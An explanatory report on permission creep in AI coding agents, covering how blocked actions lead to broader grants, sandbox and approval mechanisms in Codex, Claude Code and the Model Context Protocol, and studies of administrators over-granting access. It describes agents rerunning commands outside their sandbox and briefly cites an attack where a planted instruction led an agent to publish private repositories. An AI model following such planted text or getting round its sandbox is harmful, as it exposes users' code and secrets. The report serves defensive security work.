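# Permission creep when AI agents are given wider access after task failures

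## Agent permissions and how a failure leads to wider access

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber agencies, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It also counts privileges, meaning rights to interact with tools, users and systems, among an agent's key attributes. These rights can let an agent delete a file or pay an invoice, so its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer.

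The model only produces text. Software called a harness runs the model's tool calls and enforces its permissions. When the model outputs a tool call to run a command or change a file, the harness checks the call against its rules, then either runs it and returns the output to the model or refuses and returns an error message. Many harnesses also confine the agent to a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and commands it can reach. Some actions trigger an approval prompt, which a person or an automated reviewer must accept before the action runs. Whoever accepts can often save the answer as a standing rule, which lets later actions of the same kind run without a prompt. Outside services, such as code-hosting sites, check permissions separately. Each call to them carries an access token, a credential that determines what the service allows.

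A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to one repository (the store that holds a software project's code and its history). The scope of an agent or its token is the set of permissions it holds at a given time. A grant is a decision to add one or more permissions to a scope, and the baseline is what the agent holds before any temporary grant. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses much the same terms and describes two ways an agent can receive authority. A user can delegate their own, or an organisation can give the agent an identity with its own rights. In both cases, someone sets the scope when issuing the credential, and the part of the agent that plans its actions cannot see that scope.

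Permission settings can be very coarse. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older type of token. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, including 16 with write access, in every repository the user can reach, even though summarising one project's open issues takes just two read-only tools.

The usual standard for judging a scope is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse, since fewer could have committed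 it. A permission that an agent holds but does not need for its assigned tasks is an excess permission.

Few organisations ever applied the principle to each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the labour involved. Nobody could set up a person's access afresh for every task, so enterprises settled for permissions by role. The paper argues that software can compute a permission set each time someone assigns work to an agent, because the task arrives as machine-readable text. Parkinson and colleagues are more cautious because an agent's needs can change during a task as the work turns up new subgoals. A permission set estimated beforehand can therefore be too broad, or so narrow that the task fails.

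### One failed build, step by step

An invented company has 50 repositories and a coding agent that answers engineers' questions about them. The agent's baseline is 50 permissions, one to read each repository, and its job uses all of them. An engineer asks it to repair a failing build, the automatic process that turns a project's code into a working program. The agent reads the error log, traces the fault to an outdated version number in a settings file and corrects the number in its own working copy. When it tries to send the change to the repository, the server rejects it because the agent's token only allows reading. The agent reports that it has found the fault but cannot finish the repair.

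The engineer could make the one-line change herself, or give the agent write access to that repository alone and revoke it that evening. But a release is waiting, so on the settings page she chooses write access to all repositories with no end date, which saves her from looking up what else the build touches. The agent tries again, the build passes and she closes the ticket.

This is failure-driven widening, which means enlarging an agent's scope because a task failed or a system refused an action. The task needed one new permission but the grant added 50, so 49 were never needed, and the other was no longer needed once the build passed. The next morning the agent was back to answering questions, which requires no write access, but its scope was still twice its baseline and nobody had a reason to reopen the settings page.

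How much this harms the company depends on what input the agent later receives. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. An agent with 50 unneeded write permissions that followed the same kind of instruction could also alter the code.

A more careful engineer would have avoided the 49 by granting less, but that would not have dealt with the fiftieth. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a small example. A workflow has three steps (read an object, change a configuration, send a message), and each step needs one permission. An agent that receives all three permissions at the start has two it doesn't need at every step, for a total of six across the workflow. An agent that receives each permission when it first needs it, and never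 gives one back, has zero unneeded permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three. Granting permissions later halves the total, but both agents reach the last step with the same two unneeded permissions.

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve simulated workflows they built. Total excess averaged 26 when all permissions were granted at the start and 13 when they were granted on demand, but leftover access averaged 13 either way. It fell to zero only when each permission ended with its step. The workflows never need the same permission twice, which makes quick removal look somewhat better than it otherwise would. Yu and colleagues use "privilege creep" only for access that stays available after its last use. From here on, this report uses the broader term "permission creep" for the build-up of excess permissions over time, whatever its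 cause.

### Why access is easier to add than to remove

A missing permission produces an error message and stalls a task, which gives the person affected a reason to complain. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), a paper on how system administrators repair wrongly refused access, says that users tell administrators when a request is denied but rarely notice or complain about permissions they should not have. Excess permissions tend to come to light after an attacker has exploited them. The paper presents this as background to its diagnostic tool and does not measure it, but it seems very likely, since being able to open an extra folder causes the user no errors or delays.

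Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same asymmetry in software faults. They recommended that systems deny access by default and list what is permitted, because a mistake in such a list usually blocks legitimate access and people find it quickly. If a system instead lists what is prohibited, a mistake allows access that should have been blocked, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

The same asymmetry discourages administrators from removing permissions. They see no visible result from removing a permission that nobody needed, but will be blamed for the failure if somebody did need it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt someone who is using it. Administrators can also forget which exceptions they have made. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 people who managed access to files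 or buildings in five organisations, and one network administrator disliked making exceptions partly because it was hard to remember afterwards that they existed.

The result is a ratchet, in which people easily add permissions and seldom remove them. Agent software has so far done little to counter this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state for long periods, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them as conditions change or letting them expire. The survey also notes that the problem arises only when permissions persist between tasks. If they reset, an agent may still have far too much access for an hour, but the excess doesn't accumulate.

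### How fast excess accumulates

A simple model shows how much depends on the time for which permissions last. The model is this reference's own:

average excess = grants per month × excess permissions per grant × months each one is kept

It is an application of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law* (2008), explain how the law relates the average number of items in a system to their average arrival rate and the average time they spend there. If ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers inside on average. Here the scope corresponds to the shop and the excess permissions to the customers. The relation between these averages holds for any pattern of arrivals and any spread of durations, provided the system is stable, as the online explanation *Little's Law* (2026) sets out. Grants may therefore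 come in bursts, and some permissions may last a day and others for years.

Suppose an agent receives 4 grants a month and each brings 5 excess permissions. If each excess permission lasts one month, the agent carries 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 of them on average. If each lasts 36 months, it carries 4 × 5 × 36 = 720, even though the approvers were equally careful in both cases. If the approvers had halved the excess permissions in each grant, the agent would still carry 360 after the change, which is 18 times as many as it would carry with the original grants and removal after one month.

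If nobody removes permissions, the law no longer applies. The textbook section *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* derives it assuming that the long-run averages exist, and permissions that never end have no average duration. The excess then grows by 20 a month without leveling off, reaching 240 after one year and 720 after three.

In practice, even that line overstates growth, because the model treats each grant as independent of earlier ones. An agent is refused only when it tries something outside its scope, so a broad grant prevents later refusals and the grants that would have followed them. Suppose 1,000 excess permissions are possible, and refusals become rarer in proportion to the share the agent already holds. Monthly growth is then 20 × (1 − E/1,000), where E is the current excess. After 36 months without any removals, the agent holds about 513 excess permissions instead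 of 720, and grants have fallen from 4 a month to about 2.

The fall in grants could mean that the agent's permissions now fit its work or that it has access to nearly everything. A manager who sees only that access requests have dropped by half may assume the permissions fit. In the invented company, requests stopped after a single grant let the agent write everywhere, because no writing task would be refused for lack of access again. To distinguish the two cases, the manager also needs to track how many permissions the agent holds but does not use.

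### Other sources of excess

An agent can also hold far too much without ever having failed at anything, so a large excess is weak evidence of failure-driven widening.

The most obvious alternative is that the agent has broad access by default. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to handle procurement. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts on the first day, before any task has failed, and checks those permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then use the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments.

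Job changes also leave people with access they no longer need. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues (2007) spent three weeks inside the security group of an investment bank and visited several other banks. IT staff joked that one could trace a person's career from their access rights, which seldom shrank on promotion or transfer. People also cited cases in which 50 to 90 percent of those with access to a particular data store still had older access they no longer needed, though these figures are hearsay from the banks and therefore weak evidence. Bauer and colleagues cite the $7.2 billion trading loss that Société Générale reported in 2008, in which an employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them and had kept access rights from the old post. Six of the 13 people interviewed in Bauer's study described not hearing about staff changes that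 should have altered someone's access.

When someone gives an agent new work without changing its token, the agent keeps the access it had for its earlier work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from reported incidents, describes permissions that remain available after the conditions they were granted under have changed. In 28 of 44 such incidents, agents carried earlier access or authority into activities beyond what the user had first delegated.

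The remaining alternative explanation for an agent's wide access is that someone copied its configuration from another agent. The banks that Sinclair and colleagues studied had thousands of systems, so it was hard work to find out what access a newcomer needed. A common shortcut was to copy the rights of the "most well-endowed person in the department", and copying an agent's configuration file takes even less effort.

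A count of unused permissions on a single day is consistent with all of these explanations, so the dates of grants and the reasons for them are better evidence. Excess permissions from a broad default are present from the first day, while those left over from a job change predate the new assignment. Copied scopes match one another, even in permissions that none of their holders use. If a failure led to wider access, the record should include a refusal or a failed task shortly before the grant. Even a good record can mislead, because one cause can lead to another. If the invented company sets up ten more agents by copying the first one's configuration, all ten will start with write access to 50 repositories, but their histories will contain no failed build.

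## How agent products and protocols respond to a blocked action

When a sandbox or a server blocks an action, agent software often proposes a grant that the person only has to accept. The engineer in the invented company, by contrast, had to find a settings page before she could widen her agent's scope. When the software proposes the grants, how much access builds up depends heavily on what it offers.

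### Codex: from on-failure to on-request

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two separate controls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. In workspace-write, the usual mode for local work, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project folder, but its commands have no network access. A few subfolders stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's settings.

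Under the earlier on-failure policy, Codex ran every command in this sandbox without asking. If a command failed, Codex asked the user to approve running it again with no sandbox. As OpenAI described the policy, any failure could trigger this request, even one unrelated to the sandbox. The approval covered only that run, but it gave the command much more access than it had lacked.

OpenAI deprecated the policy on 12 February 2026. Hurd (2026), the engineer who made the change, wrote in *chore(core) Deprecate approval_policy* that the policy generally "performs worse than `on-request`" and that OpenAI wanted to have fewer sandbox configurations and make them work much better. Hurd did not mention excess access. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* recommends replacing the policy with `on-request` when a person is present and `never` when nobody is. The policy disappeared from a test version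 of the command-line tool on 24 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026).

Under on-request, the model decides when to ask for approval. It can ask before trying anything, for example before running a test suite that writes outside the project folder. Failure is still a trigger, though. If the sandbox causes an important command to fail, OpenAI instructs the model to rerun the command with a request to leave the sandbox, without messaging the user first.

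Fifteen days after the deprecation, OpenAI developer daniel-oai (2026) widened that trigger in *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* to include errors that merely look like blocked network access, such as a failed host lookup or dependency download. The test case was a new Rust program with one dependency, the package anyhow. Codex had sometimes treated the failed lookup as a temporary fault and stopped without asking for anything.

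The new instruction is reasonable, since the network is off by default and the sandbox is the most likely cause of the failure. But an outage at the package registry can produce the same error, and the user is then asked to lift the sandbox when no permission will fix the problem. OpenAI also instructs the model to be judicious about such requests and not to use other tools to get around approvals. Access can therefore still widen after a failure, even though the policy named for this behavior is gone, and it now depends on the model's judgment of why the command failed.

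### What a rerun without a sandbox adds

Suppose the build in the Rust example needs only one more permission, to connect to the registry's server. Rerunning the command outside the sandbox grants that permission, but also lets the command connect to any other server and change any file that the user's account can change, including files in the subfolders that the sandbox kept read-only.

The extra access also applies to other people's code. OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that the limits apply to the programs a command starts as well as to Codex's own file operations. Without a sandbox, those programs lose the limits too. Rust packages, for example, can contain build scripts, which run while the program compiles. If an attacker has tampered with a package, its script could copy a private key from the user's home folder and send it anywhere. In a sandbox that allows network access only to the package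 registry, the script could not reach the attacker's server.

Codex offers several ways to get past the blocked download, which differ in how much access they grant and for how long. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the guide for developers who build on Codex, lists the answers a user can give when Codex asks to run a command: accept once, accept for the session, accept with a saved rule, decline or cancel. Users can also edit the configuration, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, for setting access by folder and domain.

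| Response to the blocked download | What the agent gains | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the rerun once | No sandbox for one command | When the command finishes |
| Accept for the session | No sandbox for that type of action | When the session ends |
| Save a rule for "cargo build" | No sandbox for any command starting with those words | When someone deletes the rule |
| Turn on network access in the sandbox | Every public server, for all sandboxed commands | When someone changes the setting |
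| Allow the registry's domain in a permission profile | One domain, for all sandboxed commands | When someone changes the profile |
| Switch to full access | No sandbox and no prompts for anything | When someone switches back |

None of these options grants only the missing permission for a single command. Accepting once lasts the shortest time but removes the whole sandbox, and allowing one domain is narrow but doesn't expire.

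Narrow, permanent access is usually safer here than approving reruns outside the sandbox, even though it scores worse in the model of average excess. If a user approves 20 two-minute reruns a month, the agent spends 40 minutes without a sandbox. That is about 0.1 percent of the month, so the average excess is tiny, but a malicious build script needs only a few seconds of that time. Permanent access to a package registry adds to the average every hour of the month, but it lets an attacker do much less.

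OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives similar advice. If ordinary work keeps triggering approval requests, users should adjust the boundary instead of repeatedly approving the same exceptions. For instance, they could make one scratch folder writable. This makes temporary grants part of the agent's baseline access, so somebody has to notice when the work no longer requires them.

### How Codex saves an approval

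Standing rules are the most likely source of permission creep in Codex, because each one grants broad access indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule that allows a command lets Codex run it outside the sandbox without a prompt. The rule matches on the first words of a command. When a user adds a command to the allow list from the terminal interface, Codex saves the rule in the user's own settings, so it also applies to future sessions. A rule has fields for the pattern to match, the decision, a justification and two lists of test examples, but no field for an expiry date.

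Requests for access often come with a proposed rule. Codex can suggest one when it asks to leave the sandbox, so the user decides whether to save a permanent exception while a task is waiting. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested rule carefully. A rule for "cargo test" covers one kind of job, but a rule for "python" covers any Python program, including one the agent has just written. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command starting with "python".

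Two features of Codex limit how far an approval extends. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies, so an administrator's ban overrides a user's saved approval. Codex also splits simple chains of commands and checks each part, so permission to stage files does not carry over to a deletion command on the same line. Rules can also be narrow. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rule in the company's own setup that allows only viewing and listing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

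A session can continue long after it began, because users can resume old conversations. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's release notes, that since August 2026 a resumed Codex conversation has restored its last approval policy and permission profile. Previously, Codex could silently fall back to the current defaults. The fix protects users who chose a strict profile, but it can also restore a wide profile that a user chose to get one job done.

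### Refusing, reviewing and narrowing requests

Users can also prevent failures from leading to wider access. Under the `never` approval policy, Codex shows no approval prompts and does what it can within its sandbox, so a blocked download stays blocked. This depends on the sandbox mode, because OpenAI calls the combination of `never` and no sandbox "full access".

The granular policy lies between on-request and never. It divides prompts into five categories: leaving the sandbox, commands that a rule marks for approval, requests from connected tools, requests for added permissions, and scripts from skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs). For each category, the user chooses whether Codex shows the prompt or rejects the request automatically. A team could reject every request to leave the sandbox and still let people answer the other prompts. A fourth policy, untrusted, prompted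 before any command that wasn't on a list of known-safe commands. OpenAI retired it on 20 August 2026.

With auto-review, a second AI agent answers approval requests in place of the user. It reads the request and a compact record of the conversation, then approves or denies that one action. An approval doesn't expand the sandbox's baseline permissions. After a denial, the main agent receives different instructions than after a sandbox error. It must not pursue the same result by a workaround, and must either find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews.

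In Codex, a user can override a denial, but the override covers only that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks. This is Codex's most limited grant in duration and number of uses. It can still give broad access, because the approved action may be a command that runs without a sandbox.

OpenAI has also worked on narrower requests. A change recorded in *Agent IDE* (Hurd, 2026), a public copy of the Codex code, lets the model ask for one extra permission, such as writing to a particular folder, while staying in the sandbox. In March 2026, *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/app-server-protocol* (Mousseau, 2026) added a tool for requesting several permissions at once. The user's software can approve only some of them, so the user no longer has to choose between granting everything and letting the task fail. For network access, Codex can also prompt the user about a single server, and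 one answer releases all the waiting requests to that server.

These narrower routes help only if the model uses them. A permission profile does not apply to a command approved to run outside the sandbox, so a user who has limited access to three domains can lift that restriction for one command with a single click.

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex avoids many of these failures by installing the project's dependencies during a setup phase that has network access. Codex then removes any passwords and keys that the setup used and starts the agent, which is offline by default. If the agent discovers halfway through its work that it needs another dependency, that dependency will still be missing.

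### Claude Code

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a shell command, the user can approve it once or choose not to be asked again, which saves a standing rule for the project. Approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Rules can also deny an action or require a prompt for it.

Course slides on agent permissions from UT Austin include a sample configuration in this format. It allows searches and a few read-only commands, such as one that shows a project's recent changes. It denies administrator commands and reads of secret files, and prompts the user before running other shell commands. The slides advise adding an allow rule when a prompt becomes annoying, provided the user can explain why skipping it is safe. That condition matters because a prompt becomes annoying when the agent needs a permission often, whether or not granting it is safe.

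Claude Code's bypass mode skips approval prompts. A user who turns it on because of one blocked command also removes the check from every other command until the mode ends. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments that limit the damage, such as a container without internet access.

With sandboxing on, Claude Code responds to a failed command much as Codex does. According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation as of late 2025, the model analyses a failure that the sandbox may have caused and can retry the command with a parameter called dangerouslyDisableSandbox. The retry goes through the normal permission process, so the user sees a prompt unless a rule or mode already allows the command. The exception covers only that command, but it removes the whole sandbox. If a command tries to reach an unfamiliar domain, the user may instead see a prompt for that domain, which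 is much closer to the missing permission. Administrators can forbid unsandboxed retries with a single setting, and the model must then work within the sandbox or report that it cannot finish.

### Step-up authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which a client inside the harness calls tools that a server provides. In the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, *Authorization* sets out what should happen when a token lacks the permissions an action needs. The protocol's documents also use "scope" for a single permission, but in this report it means the whole set.

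The process, called step-up authorization, has four steps:

1. The server refuses the request with the web error code 403, the label "insufficient_scope" and a list of the permissions that the operation needs.
2. The client combines that list with all the permissions it has requested before.
3. The client asks the authorization server, which issues tokens, for a new token with the combined set. The user approves if the authorization server requires it.
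4. The client retries the operation, at most a few times, and then treats the refusal as permanent.

Suppose an agent reads a file, changes another file and comments on an issue, and the server has a separate permission for each operation. The first request carries no token, so the server returns a 401 error that names the permission to read files. The next two requests each lead to a step-up.

| Operation | Permission the server names | Permissions in the new token | Not needed for this operation |
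|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Read files | Read files | 0 |
| Change a file | Write files | Read files, write files | 1 |
| Comment on an issue | Write issues | Read files, write files, write issues | 2 |

This is the on-demand pattern that Yu and colleagues described. Each request adds only the permissions the operation lacked, as precisely as the server's permission categories allow, and the only excess is permissions left over from earlier operations. For example, the agent can still change files even if it only comments on issues from then on.

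The combining rule came from proposal SEP-2350. Some clients requested only the permissions in the latest refusal, so their new token lacked the old ones. An agent that alternated between reading files and commenting on issues would lose one permission each time it gained the other. Over ten operations, such a client needs ten authorizations and may show the user ten consent screens, while a client that combines permissions needs two authorizations. The rule may save users time and also keep them reading the consent screens, since people are likely to stop reading a screen they see ten times.

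A client could avoid the loop by keeping a separate token for each kind of operation. A stolen token would then expose less, but the agent's combined access across all its tokens would not shrink unless it gave up some permissions.

The rule's stated purpose is to preserve permissions the client was *granted*, but its second step combines those the client previously *requested*. If a client follows this step literally, its next request will include any permission the user declined earlier, and the user may accept it along with the one the task needs.

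Model Context Protocol specifies no step for reducing a client's permissions. A server can report that a token has too few permissions, but has no equivalent message for one that has too many. Under the protocol, clients should request only the permissions they need. OAuth 2.1, the general standard on which the protocol builds, also lets a client request a narrower token when it renews an old one, though the user's original consent stays as wide as before. A client can therefore drop a permission, but its developer has to add that behaviour and decide when the permission is no longer needed.

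If an agent acts under its own identity rather than a user's, its client may either try to step up or abort, and the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token needs a person's approval. Other agents cannot step up, because authorization is optional in the protocol and servers that run on the user's own machine normally take their credentials from that machine's settings. When one of these agents is refused, somebody has to widen the token by hand, as the engineer did.

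A new agent can also start with too much access. If the server's first response doesn't specify any permissions, the client requests every permission on the server's published list. The protocol's designers intend that list to cover only basic functions, but a server that lists every permission it supports will give each new client broad access before anything has failed.

### Tools that turn denials into permissions

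Cloud platforms have tools that write the missing permission for the user. IAM Policy Autopilot, which Amazon Web Services released as open source in November 2025, mainly reads a program's code and drafts the permissions the program will need. Given an access-denied error, it can also propose a policy that allows the refused action on the resource named in the message, and apply the change once the user approves it. Coding agents can call the tool through the Model Context Protocol.

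That grant is about as narrow as one based on a single error can be, and much narrower than the administrator role a hurried developer might attach instead. But an ordinary policy statement in Amazon's system has no end date, so a permission added to get through one test remains until somebody removes it. The error also shows only what would have let the action succeed, so if the agent was calling the wrong database, the tool can propose a precise permission for that database.

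A much older tool, audit2allow, does the same for SELinux, a security system that controls what programs may do on Linux computers. It reads a log of refused operations and writes rules that would have allowed them. SELinux rules apply to labels that many files share, so if a web server is refused access to one file in a user's home folder, the new rule may give it access to every file with that label. An administrator who runs the tool on a whole day's log gets rules for all the refusals in it, including any that stopped an attack.

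## How much access people grant when they fix a denial

Tools such as audit2allow generate rules from a record of the denial, but an administrator who fixes a denial by hand usually starts from a user's complaint and must first work out which of many settings blocked the request. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) was the first quantitative study of this work. It used cases from online forums and mailing lists for administrators to examine how and why fixes introduced security mistakes. In 38.1 percent of these cases, the fix granted more access than the legitimate request needed.

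That percentage covers only problems people discussed in public, which may differ from denials in general. An administrator who can fix a denial properly in a minute has no reason to post about it, so forums probably contain too many hard cases. But somebody who opens a folder to everyone and sees the error disappear has no reason to post either, so forums also miss some of the worst fixes. The rate across all denials could therefore be lower or higher. The percentage is also a share of cases, not permissions, so a fix that lets in one extra user counts the same as one that switches off access control.

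### Why fixes go too far

Xu and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to trial and error, which they argue administrators resort to largely because the software gives them too little information about the refusal. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) cite the same study's finding that 87.0 percent of administrators checked the logs, but only 1.6 percent looked at source code. Most administrators therefore have little other information when the log is vague.

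The logging paper by Shen and colleagues includes a case from vsftpd, a program that serves files for download. A user could not download a video, and the log contained only a "Permission Denied" message. The administrator gave every account full permissions on the file, then made the logged-in user its owner, then removed a setting that restricted who could log in. None of this helped, because the cause was a different setting, deny_file, which blocks any file whose name matches a pattern. But the first and third changes weakened security, and would continue to until somebody undid them. Trial and error can therefore leave excess permissions from failed guesses as well as from the one that works.

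Administrators often search online for help, where the advice can be worse than their own guesses. Shen and colleagues, in their paper on the diagnostic tool Multiview, cite a question about a refused request to Apache, a widely used web server. The top-voted answer was to disable Apache's access control completely. Cloud services seem to have similar problems. Hashmi's *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations* describes a review of 251,000 Stack Overflow posts on security and privacy, which attributes errors mainly to technical mistakes, poor usability and insufficient support.

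### One folder and five possible fixes

The Multiview paper gives an example in which the possible fixes differ widely in how much access they grant. Apache tries to read a script in a folder called scripts, and the operating system denies it access.

On Linux and other Unix systems, each file and folder has nine basic permission settings: read, write and execute for its owner, for one group of accounts and for everyone else. On a folder, read permission lets an account list the names inside, write permission lets it add or delete files, and execute permission lets it pass through the folder to reach those files. Many administrators do not know that reading a file also requires execute permission on every folder above it.

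In the example, Alice owns the folder and has all three permissions. The folder's group, which includes the account Apache runs under, can only list the contents, and everyone else has no access. The only other permission Apache needs is to pass through the folder.

Suppose the machine has 30 other ordinary accounts, none in the group, and the folder is part of a tree of 200 files and folders with identical settings. The table counts one access for each operation that one account can perform on one file or folder.

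| Fix | Who gains or loses what | New accesses | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the group execute permission on the folder | Apache can pass through | 1 | 0 |
| Make Apache the folder's owner | Apache can pass through and add or delete files, while Alice loses her access | 2 | 1 |
| Give everyone execute permission on the folder | Apache and the 30 other accounts can pass through | 31 | 30 |
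| Give everyone all permissions on the folder | Apache gains two permissions and each of the 30 accounts gains three | 92 | 91 |
| Give everyone all permissions on the whole tree | The same gains on all 200 files and folders | 18,400 | 18,399 |

All five fixes remove the error. The last is a common suggestion on forums, and according to Shen and colleagues, administrators in many real cases ended up opening the home directory and everything in it.

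The counts can also understate the harm. Alice may have left a settings file readable by everyone because nobody else could get into the folder. Once every account can get in, any user who knows or guesses the file's name can read the database password inside. Making Apache the owner adds only one unneeded access in the table, but an attacker who took over the web server could then replace the scripts it runs. The table also doesn't count Apache's ability, as owner, to change the folder's permissions.

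An administrator who repeats the refused request learns only that it now works. To detect the other 18,399 accesses, someone would have to try requests that should fail. Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) say in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that changes to access settings often get no testing, or only ad hoc manual tests.

### How Multiview finds and compares fixes

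Multiview automates the search for a narrow fix. It works on a copy of the affected system, so its experiments leave the live one alone, and proceeds in four steps:

1. It switches off all access checks in one component, such as the web server, and repeats the refused request. If the request still fails, something else must also be blocking it. Multiview then runs similar tests on individual files, folders and rules until it has found the ones responsible.
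2. It loosens each of those rules in different ways. It can give the user another role, allow more operations, or make an exception for one resource. If several rules block the request together, it combines the changes.
3. It compares the resulting configurations and discards any that allow everything another one allows and more besides.
4. It replays requests from different users before and after each remaining change, and reports which results differ.

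The third step compares configurations by how restrictive they are. For a configuration *c*, let R(*c*) be the set of all combinations of user, operation and resource that *c* allows. Configuration *c*₁ is at least as restrictive as *c*₂ if R(*c*₁) ⊆ R(*c*₂), meaning that *c*₂ allows everything *c*₁ allows.

In the folder example, giving the group execute permission allows a subset of what each of the three "everyone" fixes allows, so those three are eliminated. Making Apache the owner remains an option because it and the group fix each allow something the other doesn't. Ownership lets Apache change the folder's contents, while the group fix preserves access that Alice would lose if Apache became the owner. Multiview's report therefore offers both fixes, and the administrator has to decide whether Alice still needs the folder.

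This ordering doesn't account for how much excess access a fix grants. Suppose one fix gives the user's current role access to a single page, while another moves the user into a role with 1,000 other permissions. If only the first fix also lets the user's colleagues open the page, neither set of added permissions contains the other, so the comparison doesn't rule out the broader fix. The replayed requests in the fourth step therefore matter because they show the administrator what else the role can reach.

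Replaying every request would often be impractical. For a university department's course websites, Shen and colleagues calculated that a full check would take 5.05 billion requests. Multiview skipped the requests that the proposed changes could not affect and replayed the remaining 18,348 in 28.8 seconds.

The researchers also reproduced 112 real denials from forums and mailing lists, and Multiview diagnosed 89 of them. Each diagnosis took less than a minute, not counting the replays, and produced between one and ten possible fixes. Of the 23 it could not diagnose, 12 involved SELinux, which Multiview did not cover.

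### Twenty people and five denials

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the reports helped people choose. They recruited 11 professionals and nine computer science graduate students, and gave each of them five problems based on real cases. Each participant had a Multiview report for two or three of the problems, so each problem had ten attempts with a report and ten without. Participants could read the logs and configuration files, search the web and try changes in a virtual machine for up to 30 minutes. A security expert judged whether each fix was safe in its context.

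| Cause of the denial | Insecure fixes without a report | Insecure fixes with a report |
|---|---|---|
| User missing from a file-system group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server unable to pass through a folder | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| User missing from a web-server group | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Address wrongly on a blocklist | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Misused logical operators in the settings | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

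Participants with a report made insecure fixes in one of 50 attempts (2 percent), compared with 22 of 50 (44 percent) for those without one. Their diagnosis time was also 62 percent shorter on average, even though they had more to read.

The drop from 22 to one is too large to attribute to chance, but the 44.0 percent is a poor estimate of how often administrators grant too much access at work. The researchers chose the problems, and participants repaired unfamiliar machines they would never have to run. The rate also varied greatly with difficulty. Nobody made an insecure fix on the simplest problem, with or without a report, which suggests that people grant too much access mainly when they cannot easily find the cause or a narrow fix.

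The problem that led to the most insecure fixes involved a student volunteer who needed to see this year's graduate applications. The server allowed only admission officers into that folder. Four participants added the volunteer to the admission officers' group, whose members could also read sensitive files such as financial records. Two others let every student see the applications, and two loosened file permissions that had nothing to do with the denial. Some participants made more than one mistake. Those who used the officers' group had found the right rule, but they reused an existing role instead of writing a new rule for one folder, which would have taken more work.

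One participant did the same thing despite having a Multiview report, which listed what else the volunteer would be able to open. The participant followed intuition and ignored that part of the report. Better diagnosis makes a narrow fix easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that the person making the change will choose it.

### More informative denial messages

A diagnostic tool has to reconstruct why a request was refused, although the software that refused it usually had that information. In their logging paper, Shen and colleagues examined how much of this information five server programs logged. At default settings, between 14.1 and 64.7 percent of the places in the code that could deny access logged no message, depending on the program.

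Many of the existing denial messages left out who was refused, what operation they attempted or what resource they tried to use. In the PostgreSQL database, for example, a common message names the table but not the role that was refused or the privilege it lacked. PostgreSQL has 12 privileges, so an administrator who can't tell which one is missing may well grant them all.

The missing details were usually easy to obtain, because in 70.8 to 100 percent of cases they were available in the same function that performed the check. The researchers built a tool, SecLog, that finds where details are missing and helps developers add them. Across ten server programs, it added 380 messages and improved 550 others. The researchers submitted 114 of these changes to the programs' developers, who had accepted 70 by the time of the paper.

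The researchers tested the new messages by giving 32 system administrators problems from a set of six, three on vsftpd and three on PostgreSQL. The two groups differed only in the log messages they saw. Administrators with the original messages made 27 insecure fixes, while those with the improved messages made one and took 64.2 percent less time to diagnose the problems. In the vsftpd case with the blocked video, an improved message names the deny_file setting, so the administrator can change the pattern without touching the file's permissions or the login rules.

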